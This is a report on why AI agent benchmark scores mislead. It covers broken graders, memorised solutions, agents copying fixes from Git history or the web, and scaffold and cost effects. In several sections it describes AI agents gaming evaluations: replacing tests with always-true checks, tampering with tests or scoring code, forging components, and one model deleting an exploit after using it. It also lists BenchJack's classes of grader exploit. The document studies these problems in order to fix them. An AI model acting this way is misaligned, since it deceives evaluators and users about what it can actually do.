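| SWE-Lancer | An agent can replace the tests | 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | The tests try too few kinds of input | Scores about 31 points too high |
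| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Changes to websites have broken the graders | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The do-nothing agent passes only 6% of τ-bench's retail tasks, which include fewer impossible requests than the airline tasks. The agent that prints the database exploits a different weakness. In a few tasks, the grader only searches the agent's messages for certain text from the database, so printing everything guarantees a match.

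WebArena's graders have a similar problem because their text searches ignore extra, irrelevant content. The language model that judges other answers also makes mistakes. In one task, it accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a journey when the correct answer was 63 minutes. It also accepted an empty reply to tasks whose correct answer was "N/A".

SWE-Lancer uses tasks from paid freelance programming work. Its tests are in a password-protected archive, but the agent can see the names of the files inside and overwrite them without the password. The agent could replace every test with a statement that is always true, such as 1 = 1, and get a perfect score.

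In KernelBench, agents write kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The grader runs each kernel on random numbers and compares its output with a correct program's. It changes the numbers but never the input's size or arrangement in memory, so a kernel that works for only one size can pass. The 31-point estimate comes from re-examining kernels that another research team had published.

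OSWorld's fault lowers scores because some of its graders look for particular elements on live web pages. Website redesigns had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks that Zhu and colleagues checked. They estimate that this lowered the Chrome score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 percentage points, the most that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could lower it. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, those 13 tasks could lower a score by at most 3.5 points.

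These effects differ in their relevance to published scores. The KernelBench estimate concerns programs that an AI system had produced. The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show what an agent could score without the skill being tested, not that ordinary agents get their points this way. For example, an airline agent that looks up the rules and correctly refuses an impossible request deserves the point, even though it also leaves the database unchanged. Still, if a useless agent can score 38% on a benchmark, its score cannot be used to distinguish it from a mediocre agent.

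The checklist is a quick way to find faults in a benchmark's overall design, and the researchers used it to repair a cybersecurity benchmark. It is less suited to finding individual faulty tasks. SWE-bench Verified satisfied every item on task validity, partly because its tasks came from real issues with working fixes, but OpenAI's engineers later found serious flaws in 82 of those tasks.

### Successes that WebArena-Lite's grader missed

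*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) checked how often a grader wrongly rejects completed work. Agents built on GPT-5.5 attempted all 165 WebArena-Lite tasks, and people then reviewed every run that the automatic grader had failed. The reviewers looked first at the state of the website, then at screenshots, the record of actions and the final answer. They could not count a run as a success just because the agent claimed it was.

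The researchers tested four settings. All included software that kept a running record of the agent's progress, and two also gave the agent written guides to many of the tasks. Each setting limited the agent to either 15 or 25 actions.

| Setting | Passed by the grader | Passed after human review | Successes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no guide | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 |
| 15 actions, guide | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 |
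| 25 actions, no guide | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 |
| 25 actions, guide | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 |

Human reviewers found that 8% to 11% of the rejected runs had succeeded, which raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. These runs had typically been rejected because of an unexpected answer format, harmless extra text or changes to a website that the final check missed. Most of the rejections were correct, however. In the best setting, 102 runs still counted as failures after review, and in 32 of them the agent mainly scrolled up and down a page without learning anything new.

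The corrections also changed some comparisons between settings. According to the automatic grader, the agent without a guide completed six fewer tasks with 25 actions than with 15. After human review, the difference was one task. With 15 actions, the guide made no difference in the automatic scores, but reviewers counted three more successes with it than without it. Each agent attempted each task only once, so differences this small may be due to chance. Even so, the corrections show that a grader's mistakes can affect some agents more than others.

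Because the reviewers looked only at failed runs, their corrections could only raise the scores. Wrong answers that the grader accepted still count as successes. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's graders accept some wrong answers, so the corrected scores may be too high. Subtracting one study's estimate from the other's would not fix this, because the two teams tested different agents. A better audit would also review a random sample of the runs that passed.

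Reviewers also have to decide what the task required. In one run, the agent found the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport but wrote its final action in an invalid format. Someone studying how well agents find information might call this a success, even though a user would never have received the answer. Gan and colleagues sent ambiguous cases to a second reviewer, but they acknowledge that the labels still depend on judgment.

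### Proving a fault by running the grader

Auditors can settle some disagreements by giving a grader an answer they already know is right or wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used this approach to audit 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding agents. Agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI carried out the audit. Before calling a test too strict, they had to write another fix that satisfied the instructions and show that the test rejected it.

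At least one of the two companies' agents found such a fault in 1,091 tasks (48%), and both found one in 963 of these. Running the test proves that it rejects a particular fix, but someone still has to decide whether that fix satisfies the instructions. The 48% does not apply to benchmarks whose tasks people had already screened, such as SWE-bench Verified.

*Veritas* (2026) applies a similar method to other kinds of grader. It found weak grading in 57 of 146 τ²-bench tasks. In 33 of these, the grader rejected an agent that did nothing, but it wrongly accepted a nearly correct result. In the other 24, an agent could pass the database comparison by doing nothing, as in the original τ-bench. The tests for Terminal-Bench 4.0 did better, wrongly accepting a deliberately damaged result in 6 of 66 tasks.

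The same researchers also tested the language model that grades MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for using software tools. When the grader received an identical answer more than once, its verdict changed in 72 of 500 tasks. In 47 tasks, it rejected a correct answer that had been reworded. Part of the variation in an agent's score on such a benchmark therefore comes from the grader.

A fault can change scores without changing which agent comes first. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) describes a program that searches tests for names, file locations and exact messages that the instructions omit. In 25 of the 98 tasks in SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark, a test depended on a name or location that an agent could not reasonably infer. Parts of the software affected by this fault failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without it.

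SWE-Milestone's faulty tests favoured agents that reproduced the names used in the original code. Removing those tests left the overall ranking largely intact, although scores within individual projects shifted. A flawed benchmark can thus rank agents roughly correctly even if it poorly estimates how often each one succeeds. This result comes from one benchmark and 35 published runs, so it may not hold where agents' scores are closer together or one agent has memorised more of the original code.

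### OpenAI as auditor and competitor

OpenAI sells coding agents and had a commercial interest in the results of its SWE-bench Pro audit. A model from its competitor Anthropic held the highest score on the benchmark. In a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests, according to The Decoder. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in June 2026, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points overall and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8. Claude Code running Fable 5 took first place with 77.

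The timing also suited OpenAI. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the company announced the audit as it released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

There is still good reason to believe the main finding. The LessWrong post had criticised the benchmark in February, before the audit, and Scale later found faulty instructions or tests in a similar share of the tasks. Separately, Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI had also been willing to criticise SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create.

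OpenAI's interest matters more for its verdicts on individual tasks, because whether an agent should have inferred a missing requirement is often a close call. Outsiders cannot check most of these verdicts. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including the hidden requirements of its tests and a second score on any cleaner set of tasks. With OpenAI's verdicts, other researchers could recalculate past scores without the broken tasks and see whether the ranking of Codex and its competitors changed.

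## High scores without the skill: memorised solutions and exploited graders

An agent can pass a sound task without the skill the benchmark was designed to test. The model may have learned the answer in training, or the agent may find it during the run or trick the grader. In coding benchmarks, copying answers during the run has had the largest measured effect on scores.

### How answers get into training data

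Developers train language models on text and code, much of it from the public web, and SWE-bench's tasks come from the same place. A bug in Django, for example, appears on GitHub as an issue, a discussion, a fix and a set of tests. The fix appears again in the release notes and in every later version of the code. Once researchers turn the bug into a benchmark task, copies of the task and its solution circulate too. A developer can therefore train a model on the answers without meaning to, which researchers call contamination.

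Benchmark designers can put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in their files so that developers know to leave those files out of training. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for these strings and that designers protect published datasets with passwords. Neither measure covers Django's own copy of the fix, which has no canary string.

### What models remembered from SWE-bench Verified

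OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning described this setting as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add it in version 4.1, and the reasoning showed familiarity with the release notes. GPT-5.2's success on the 31 almost impossible tasks also suggested contamination.

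OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had up to 15 turns to get the tested model to reveal what it remembered. GPT-5 could change its questions and instructions, and could write the first words of the tested model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information had appeared, from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 knew the answers, a second judge checked the strong cases to make sure it had not given too much away.

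All three models reproduced memorised details of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini gave details of a bug in Django's username check and the corrected code, including the line numbers. Claude named the file and function that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had changed, and reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Given part of an issue's title, GPT-5.2 produced the two lines that Django's developers had added to avoid an unnecessary database query at login.

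Reproducing a long comment word for word is strong evidence that a model saw the code in training, because it could hardly happen by chance. It is weaker evidence that the model needed its memory to solve the task, or that its memory was accurate enough to solve it. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's login fix as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the two lines too early in the function, before the code that looks for a username supplied under another name. That version could reject valid logins on a site that identifies people by email address.

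The test also can't show how many points memorisation adds to a score. The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, but subtracting 6.2 points from GPT-5.2's score would be a guess. The model may have solved some of the 31 by inferring the missing details from nearby code. Memory may also have helped it with easier tasks, some of which it would have solved anyway. OpenAI says it found evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen, but it did not publish the size of the effect or how many tasks were strongly contaminated. Measuring the effect directly would require retraining the same model without the benchmark's code.

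A rougher test for memorisation compares how models perform on familiar and unfamiliar code. In *The SWE-bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and colleagues asked models to name the file containing a bug after reading only the issue. The best models were right 76% of the time on SWE-bench, compared with 53% on projects outside it. The gap suggests memorisation, though models may know the layout of famous projects without remembering particular fixes.

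### Does removing memory lower the score?

*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the effect. The researchers tested three models that anyone can download: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agents attempted each task in SWE-bench Multilingual three times; the benchmark has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The researchers removed later versions of the code from the environment and cut off the internet in half of the conditions. The same three models then read every trajectory and voted on whether the agent had used a shortcut, which included writing code from memory.

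Even when the models had no internet access, the judges decided that 15% to 26% of all runs had passed with the help of a shortcut. The models most likely recalled the fixes from memory, since the environment no longer contained them. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of newly written tasks, the figure was zero for two of the models and 7.7% for DeepSeek.

The researchers then told the agents to work out their own solutions instead of using remembered ones. On SWE-bench Multilingual without the internet, the share of runs that passed with a shortcut fell to between 3% and 7%, but the pass rates barely changed. GLM's went from 75.1% to 75.0%, DeepSeek's from 71.2% to 73.1% and Qwen's from 76.9% to 79.0%. The models may have been able to solve these tasks without remembered solutions, or they may have kept using them without mentioning it, since the judges could recognise memory only from what an agent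 wrote and did. In either case, subtracting the remembered tasks from the earlier scores would not have predicted the new pass rates.

With the same method, OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but the cases were much rarer and less serious. No model recited a complete reference solution, though these solutions change 107 lines on average, which makes them harder to recite than a two-line fix. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that memorisation could still affect their revised version, since its public fixes are older than the models they tested.

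### Copying the answer during the run

SWE-bench Pro had a more serious leak. Its tasks come with a copy of the project's files and their Git history, a record of every change. VentureBeat reports that the history included the fix, so an agent could look it up and copy it. Agents with internet access could also find the fix on GitHub.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this solution contamination and distinguishes it from training contamination. An agent can copy an answer that was not in its model's training data, so even tasks newer than the model can be affected. Evaluators can quickly remove a leaked answer from the test environment, but they cannot remove it from a trained model.

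According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro because agents were copying solutions from the projects' histories. The firm's *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that its index included a selection of hard Pro tasks only from May to June 2026. The data company Datacurve had reported such copying in May. Datacurve had an interest in the result because it makes DeepSWE, which replaced Pro in the index, but several other groups have found the same thing.

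*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an audit by Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer. Cursor had an agent review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, without telling the agent which runs had passed. The agent found that Claude had looked up the fix on the web in 57% of runs and had taken it from the project's history in 9%. Among the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the answer.

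Cursor then removed the history, blocked almost all internet access and ran the models again. Ludwig and colleagues made a similar comparison, but they removed later history from both conditions and varied only internet access.

| Benchmark | Model | Open | Restricted | Drop in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 | Jain |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 | Jain |
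| Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 | Jain |
| Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 | Jain |
| Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 | Jain |
| Multilingual | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 12.7 | Ludwig and colleagues |
| Multilingual | GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 12.6 | Ludwig and colleagues |
| Multilingual | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 9.4 | Ludwig and colleagues |

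These drops are much better evidence of inflated scores than the recall test, because they come from the same model on the same tasks. But an agent without the internet also loses access to documentation and software packages. On DeepSWE, where Ludwig and colleagues found few successful shortcuts, cutting off the internet lowered scores by 1.5 to 4.4 points. Part of the larger drops in the table may therefore come from losing legitimate help, or from chance.

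The drops are also far smaller than the amount of copying. If Claude Opus 4.8 had failed every SWE-bench Pro task for which it retrieved the answer, its score would have fallen from 87% to about 32%, but it fell only to 73%. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in an unnamed leading model, which had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The 114 tasks it lost are 16% of the benchmark, close to the 14-point drop that Cursor measured. Agents evidently copy many answers that they could have worked out or remembered.

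The effect also differs between models, so it can change a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 13.4 points in the open condition and by 7.6 in the restricted one. Composer 2.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 in the open condition and nearly three points lower in the restricted one. Jain also reports that the models copied more when Cursor told them to work without stopping, so the size of the drop partly depends on the prompt.

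At least one developer has published a score that relied on copying. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model IQuest-Coder-V1 took about a quarter of its correct answers from project histories when it achieved its advertised 81.4% on SWE-bench. Copying also occurs outside coding. NIST cites tests by Scale AI in which models searched the web for the answers to benchmark questions. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered their performance by about 15%.

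### Why agents look for the answer

Looking up a fix is not always wrong, since an engineer who finds that someone has already repaired a bug would normally use the repair. Ludwig and colleagues' standard prompt neither allowed nor forbade this, and agents with internet access tried some kind of shortcut in 61% to 90% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual. When the researchers told the agents to build the solution independently, the figure fell to between 10% and 14%, and pass rates fell to almost the same level as when the researchers cut off the internet. Much of the copying may reflect unclear rules, because most of these agents complied when told not to copy.

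Training can also teach a model to search for answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, for example by passing the tests. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, reports that this happened when the AI company Poolside trained its Laguna M.1 model. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard, but its scores on other benchmarks did not rise similarly. The model had learned to find the reference solutions in the projects' histories. Poolside removed them, then discovered that the model had other ways of getting the reward.

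Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether agents still look for answers when none are available. The 20 tasks came from a private collection based on three large projects, including the Linux operating system. Gui removed later versions of the code, blocked internet access and ran each agent three times per task. Nearly all of the eight main models searched for the answer at some point, mostly on the harder tasks. Some looked through Git's internal storage, and others searched the whole computer for a newer copy of the project.

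Gui concludes that the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. Poolside's experience makes that plausible, but Gui observed only the finished models, so the experiment cannot establish where the habit came from. The definition of an attempt is also broad. It includes listing the installed software, which an engineer might do for ordinary reasons, as Gui accepts for one of the tasks.

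Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately as a baseline, made essentially no attempts, although the same model retrieved most of its successful answers in Cursor's audit. The two tests used different tasks, prompts and reasoning settings, and Gui's agents could read files but not change them. Neither result is therefore a fixed property of the model. A developer can't show that its agent is honest in general by reporting good behaviour in one environment.

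### Graders that pass an agent for doing nothing

Some graders will accept a run in which the agent has no answer. Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a program called BenchJack to find such weaknesses. BenchJack directs a coding agent to study how the benchmark works and where the grader handles anything a tested agent could change. The coding agent then searches for flaws, and finally writes and tests an exploit to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

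The team tried BenchJack on ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, WebArena, OSWorld and AgentBench. It produced a working exploit for each and reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, fewer than 90% of the tasks were exploitable because its environments use different graders. BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws, which the team sorted into eight classes.

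| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change something the grader depends on |
| Answers within reach | The agent can read the reference solution |
| Unsafe execution | The grader runs material written by the agent as part of its own program |
| Persuadable judge | Text in the agent's answer can influence the language model that grades it |
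| Weak text matching | An answer can pass by containing the expected words |
| Gaps in the grading logic | The agent can earn full marks by meeting an easier condition |
| Misplaced trust | The grader accepts results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that it doesn't need, such as control of the whole computer |

SWE-bench Verified's main flaw is that its harness runs the tests in the same environment where it installs the agent's change, then accepts the results reported there. A malicious change can therefore alter those results. WebArena's main flaws were that agents could reach the answers and that its text matching was weak.

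The ten working exploits are more informative than the count of 219 flaws, because some flaws cannot be exploited on their own. Most affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so a benchmark with many small flaws may be safer than one with a single flaw in its basic design.

The Berkeley team had published an earlier stage of the project, covering eight benchmarks, in April 2026. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team scored 100% on six of them and about 98% on GAIA. GAIA is not among the ten benchmarks in the later paper.

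### Have agents actually fooled the graders?

BenchJack's results show that an agent could get a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified by attacking the grader, but they don't show that any published score was obtained this way. The Berkeley team told its agent to find exploits, not to fix a bug as in an ordinary test. Finding out whether agents also attack the grader in ordinary tests requires reading their trajectories.

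In 2025, CAISI used a language model to search the records of its own past tests for cheating, and people checked each case of successful cheating that the model reported. Hamin and Edelman give the share of runs in which agents succeeded by cheating.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of security puzzles | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
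| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Crashed a server without using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

These are minimum figures, since the search may have missed cases. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, some agents edited SWE-bench's test files, but this had no effect because the harness restores the files before grading.

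CAISI's rates for copying are far lower than the 63% that Cursor found in 2026. CAISI tested older models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, on a different version of SWE-bench. Jain's results suggest that the models themselves have changed, because restricting access lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro by less than a point and Claude Opus 4.8's by about 14. CAISI's low rates are therefore no longer a good guide to how often the leading agents copy.

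METR has seen more direct attacks on graders. According to NIST, METR observed in January 2025 that models often raised their scores by changing the tests or scoring code, or by finding the answer used to check their work. Wang and colleagues cite a later METR finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed their evaluations in more than 30% of runs. That rate came from a set of AI research tasks, and METR found far less gaming in its general software tasks.

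More recently, Dan and colleagues tested agents on the revised SWE-bench Pro. When agents could not download a software component they needed, a few made a fake one outside the code change they submitted. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did something like this in three of the 642 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and another model, Inkling, also forged a component. All of these runs passed when the grader used the agent's own environment and failed when it used a clean one.

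These findings suggest that tampering with graders has added little to coding scores, while copying has added a lot to some of them. Graders remain a serious weakness, because agents that search harder for ways to pass are more likely to find the flaws BenchJack identified. METR's August 2026 investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken out of a security test found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

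### Isolation

Evaluators can prevent most copying by keeping the answers out of the agent's reach. Epoch AI removes all later history from each project and gives agents no network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The Center for AI Safety also found agents copying fixes when it tested models on SWE-bench Pro. It hid the history and blocked GitHub's addresses, but warns in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that stronger models may find another way to get the fixes.

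Dan and colleagues therefore block everything except the connection to the model. In one run, Gemini disguised a request to a software download service as traffic to the model, and the system refused it. Blocking only GitHub would not have stopped that request.

Isolation also has to protect the grader. Dan and colleagues copy the agent's change into a fresh environment before running the tests, so anything else the agent altered stays behind. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which describes a new coding benchmark, goes further by treating the agent's code as potentially hostile. Its grader rebuilds the program from source, blocks it from reading the expected results or changing the score, and gives zero if the tests fail to run. The benchmark's designers also attacked their own graders during development.

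Fixing an existing benchmark is harder. Wang and colleagues had another agent repair the flaws, and nearly all of the original exploits stopped working. But when they ran BenchJack again, it found new exploits, and the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable because their designs did not properly separate the agent from the grader. The team audited the 89-task version of Terminal-Bench, but the current version uses a separate grading environment.

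Three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks to below 10% on the four better-designed benchmarks, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits, and a more capable agent might still find one.

Isolation makes a test less like ordinary work, in which agents can look things up. Jain argues that open access is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to test how well an agent uses a project's surroundings. The restricted score is the better measure of whether an agent can repair an unfamiliar bug.

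### Private tasks

An agent cannot remember or look up the solution to a task that nobody has published. Scale Labs therefore keeps part of SWE-bench Pro private, and builds that part from start-ups' code. Artificial Analysis now uses FrontierCode 2.0, whose 132 tasks are also unpublished.

Keeping tasks private does not stop agents from exploiting a weak grader, and the agents in Gui's tests searched for answers even on private tasks. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty instructions or tests, such as those that led OpenAI to call about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks broken. If a private task is based on public code, its solution may also be online. FrontierCode's tasks come from real open-source projects, so an agent may be able to find the original change. Artificial Analysis gives agents internet access on this benchmark and relies on reviewing their trajectories.

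### Reviewing trajectories

Trajectory review can catch copying that a pass rate doesn't show. On FrontierCode, a program first searches each trajectory for signs of copying, such as visits to the original pull request. Some signs result in an automatic score of zero. If a passing run shows other signs, a language model judges it. On Terminal-Bench, a language model reviews every passing run. Artificial Analysis scores flagged runs as zero and publishes the share of attempts that lost a pass this way. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team also reviews logs.

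Reported cheating rates depend on what reviewers count as cheating, so readers can't compare rates from different studies without checking the definitions. On Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis does not penalise an agent that searches for the solution, finds nothing and then works it out. Gui counts such a search as an attempt to cheat, as do Ludwig and colleagues. Gui treats code written from memory as honest work, but Ludwig and colleagues count it as a shortcut.

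Reviewers also make mistakes. Ludwig and colleagues compared their three judge models with people who read some of the same Qwen trajectories. The models and the people agreed on whether the agent had attempted a shortcut in 87.8% of cases, and on whether it had succeeded in 82.3%. Agreement was highest when agents had internet access and no instruction against copying, probably because the copying was frequent and obvious. This error rate matters little when most runs contain a shortcut, but if only 1% do, errors could outnumber the real cases. CAISI had people confirm every successful case for its published figures, which prevents false accusations but does not find the cases the model missed.

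Some cheating leaves little evidence. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a test version of its Claude Mythos model deleted an exploit after using it. A complete log kept outside the agent's control would still record the deletion. A memorised answer is harder to detect, because a model can write the correct fix from memory and leave no sign of this in the trajectory.

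## How scaffolds, budgets and grading software change a score

The same model can get different scores on the same tasks if the scaffold, budget or grading software differs. To measure each effect, researchers change one of the three, keep everything else the same and compare the scores. Rerunning the unchanged setup shows how much of the difference could be due to chance.

Keeping the model the same is hard because a provider can update it without changing its name. Together AI, a company that runs models for other developers, did this when it switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version. Researchers who tested "DeepSeek R1" before and after the switch were testing two different models. The switch was noticed by the team that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that has made some of the largest comparisons of this kind.

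### One model in different scaffolds

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paper, from October 2025, reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. Most of the scaffolds were built for a particular benchmark. The researchers also built a general-purpose scaffold, the Generalist, and tried it on three benchmarks. The specialised scaffold scored higher than the Generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified.

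CORE-Bench Hard is based on 45 scientific papers, and CORE-Agent is the scaffold made for it. HAL's pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* list later results.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Generalist | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9% | Not listed | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 35.6% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 33.3% | 77.8% |

Opus 4.1 beat the newer Opus 4.5 by 9 points with CORE-Agent, but Opus 4.5 won by 36 with Claude Code. The first gap is only four papers and could be chance, but the second is 16. According to HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, the team declared the benchmark solved after the Claude Code result and some manual corrections to the grading. The new scaffold probably accounts for about 36 of the 53 points in Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95%, and the corrections for the rest.

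Scaffolds can differ greatly in the instructions and tool descriptions they send to the model before an agent starts work. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that Claude Code sends about 12,800 tokens, including descriptions of 18 tools, and Codex sends about 11,400, with 21 tools. The simplest scaffold in the comparison sends 240 tokens describing a single tool for running commands.

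Switching scaffolds often has little effect on coding scores. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about as many tasks as repeating a run unchanged did. Where the data could set an upper limit on the difference between two scaffolds, that limit was 2 to 5 points. But OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

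HAL's larger gaps are consistent with this. Liu and Han compared three widely used coding scaffolds, while HAL compared specialised research scaffolds with one general design, mostly in single runs. Well-made scaffolds may differ little on average, but a poor match between scaffold and model can still lower a score by many points.

Scaffolds seem to affect cost more consistently than accuracy. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), changing the scaffold moved the pass rate by 0 to 8 points, which could be chance with only 50 tasks. But the tokens used per solved task differed 40-fold. Liu and Han found much smaller differences in cost, ranging from under 10% to three- or fourfold, depending on the model.

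### Reasoning effort and money

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting. HAL compared lower and higher settings for four models in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. These 21 include ties, although the paper's abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy" in most runs.

On CORE-Bench Hard, higher reasoning effort lowered Opus 4.1's score with CORE-Agent from 51.1% to 42.2%, but raised o4-mini's score with the Generalist agent from 15.6% to 35.6%. If effort made no difference, about half of the comparisons would still show a drop by chance. HAL's result is therefore good evidence that extra reasoning did not reliably raise scores, but weak evidence that it lowered them. The high-effort setting for Anthropic's models was also only 4,096 tokens, and all the models date from 2025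 or earlier.

Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy. On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper run scored at least as well as the most expensive one. On AssistantBench, which tests time-consuming web research, OpenAI's o3 scored 38.8% for $15, while Opus 4.1 at high effort scored 13.8% for $780.

Many of HAL's dollar figures are too high, though. Liu (2026) recalculated results from HAL's published logs in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*. HAL's logging software often recorded a model call twice, once in a general-purpose wrapper and again in the model provider's own software, and the cost calculation added both. The reported usage was exactly double in 70 of the 134 runs with logs and correct in 46. One Opus 4.1 run listed at $149.98 actually cost $74.99.

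Only some costs were doubled, so a run could look more expensive than another that had actually cost more. HAL now warns about this on each benchmark page, so the GAIA costs given earlier may also be too high. Double counting cannot explain the AssistantBench gap, which is more than 50-fold.

### Odd behaviour in the logs

HAL's researchers also had a language model search the logs of four benchmarks for particular behaviours, then checked samples of its flags by hand and agreed with 87% to 100% of them. In eight AssistantBench runs, agents came across the correct answer in a published copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. One agent, asked for the restaurant nearest to a park that stayed open late, found its own question on Hugging Face with the answer "McDonald's", then searched for the restaurant's opening hours to confirm the answer.

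In τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. This error and a refusal to act both count as zero in a pass rate, although the difference would matter to the customer.

Some scores were wrong because of the scaffold. AssistantBench tells agents to return an empty answer if they cannot find the information, but the scaffold had a different way to signal failure. Claude Opus 4 used the scaffold's signal and explained what was missing, and the grader treated the explanation as an answer. τ-bench's official "few-shot" scaffold shows the model worked examples, and these included tasks from the test itself. HAL discarded those results after spending about $1,000 on them.

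### Runs that never reached the grader

On τ-bench's airline tasks, HAL compared the Generalist with Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for the benchmark. Liu examined the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. Across nine models, the Generalist's published score was 13 points lower. The cause was a mismatch between the scaffold and the grading software:

1. τ-bench grades a run only when the conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer answers a message with a stop signal.
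2. The Generalist often finishes its work, sends a closing message and quits.
3. The simulated customer usually does not answer that message with the stop signal, so the grader never checks the database.
4. The software stores a score of zero, exactly as it would for a failed run.

As a result, 98% of Tool-Calling's runs reached the grader, but only 51% of the Generalist's did. Liu replayed the agents' saved actions in the benchmark's environment and applied the original grading rule. The Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, which closed its 13-point gap with Tool-Calling.

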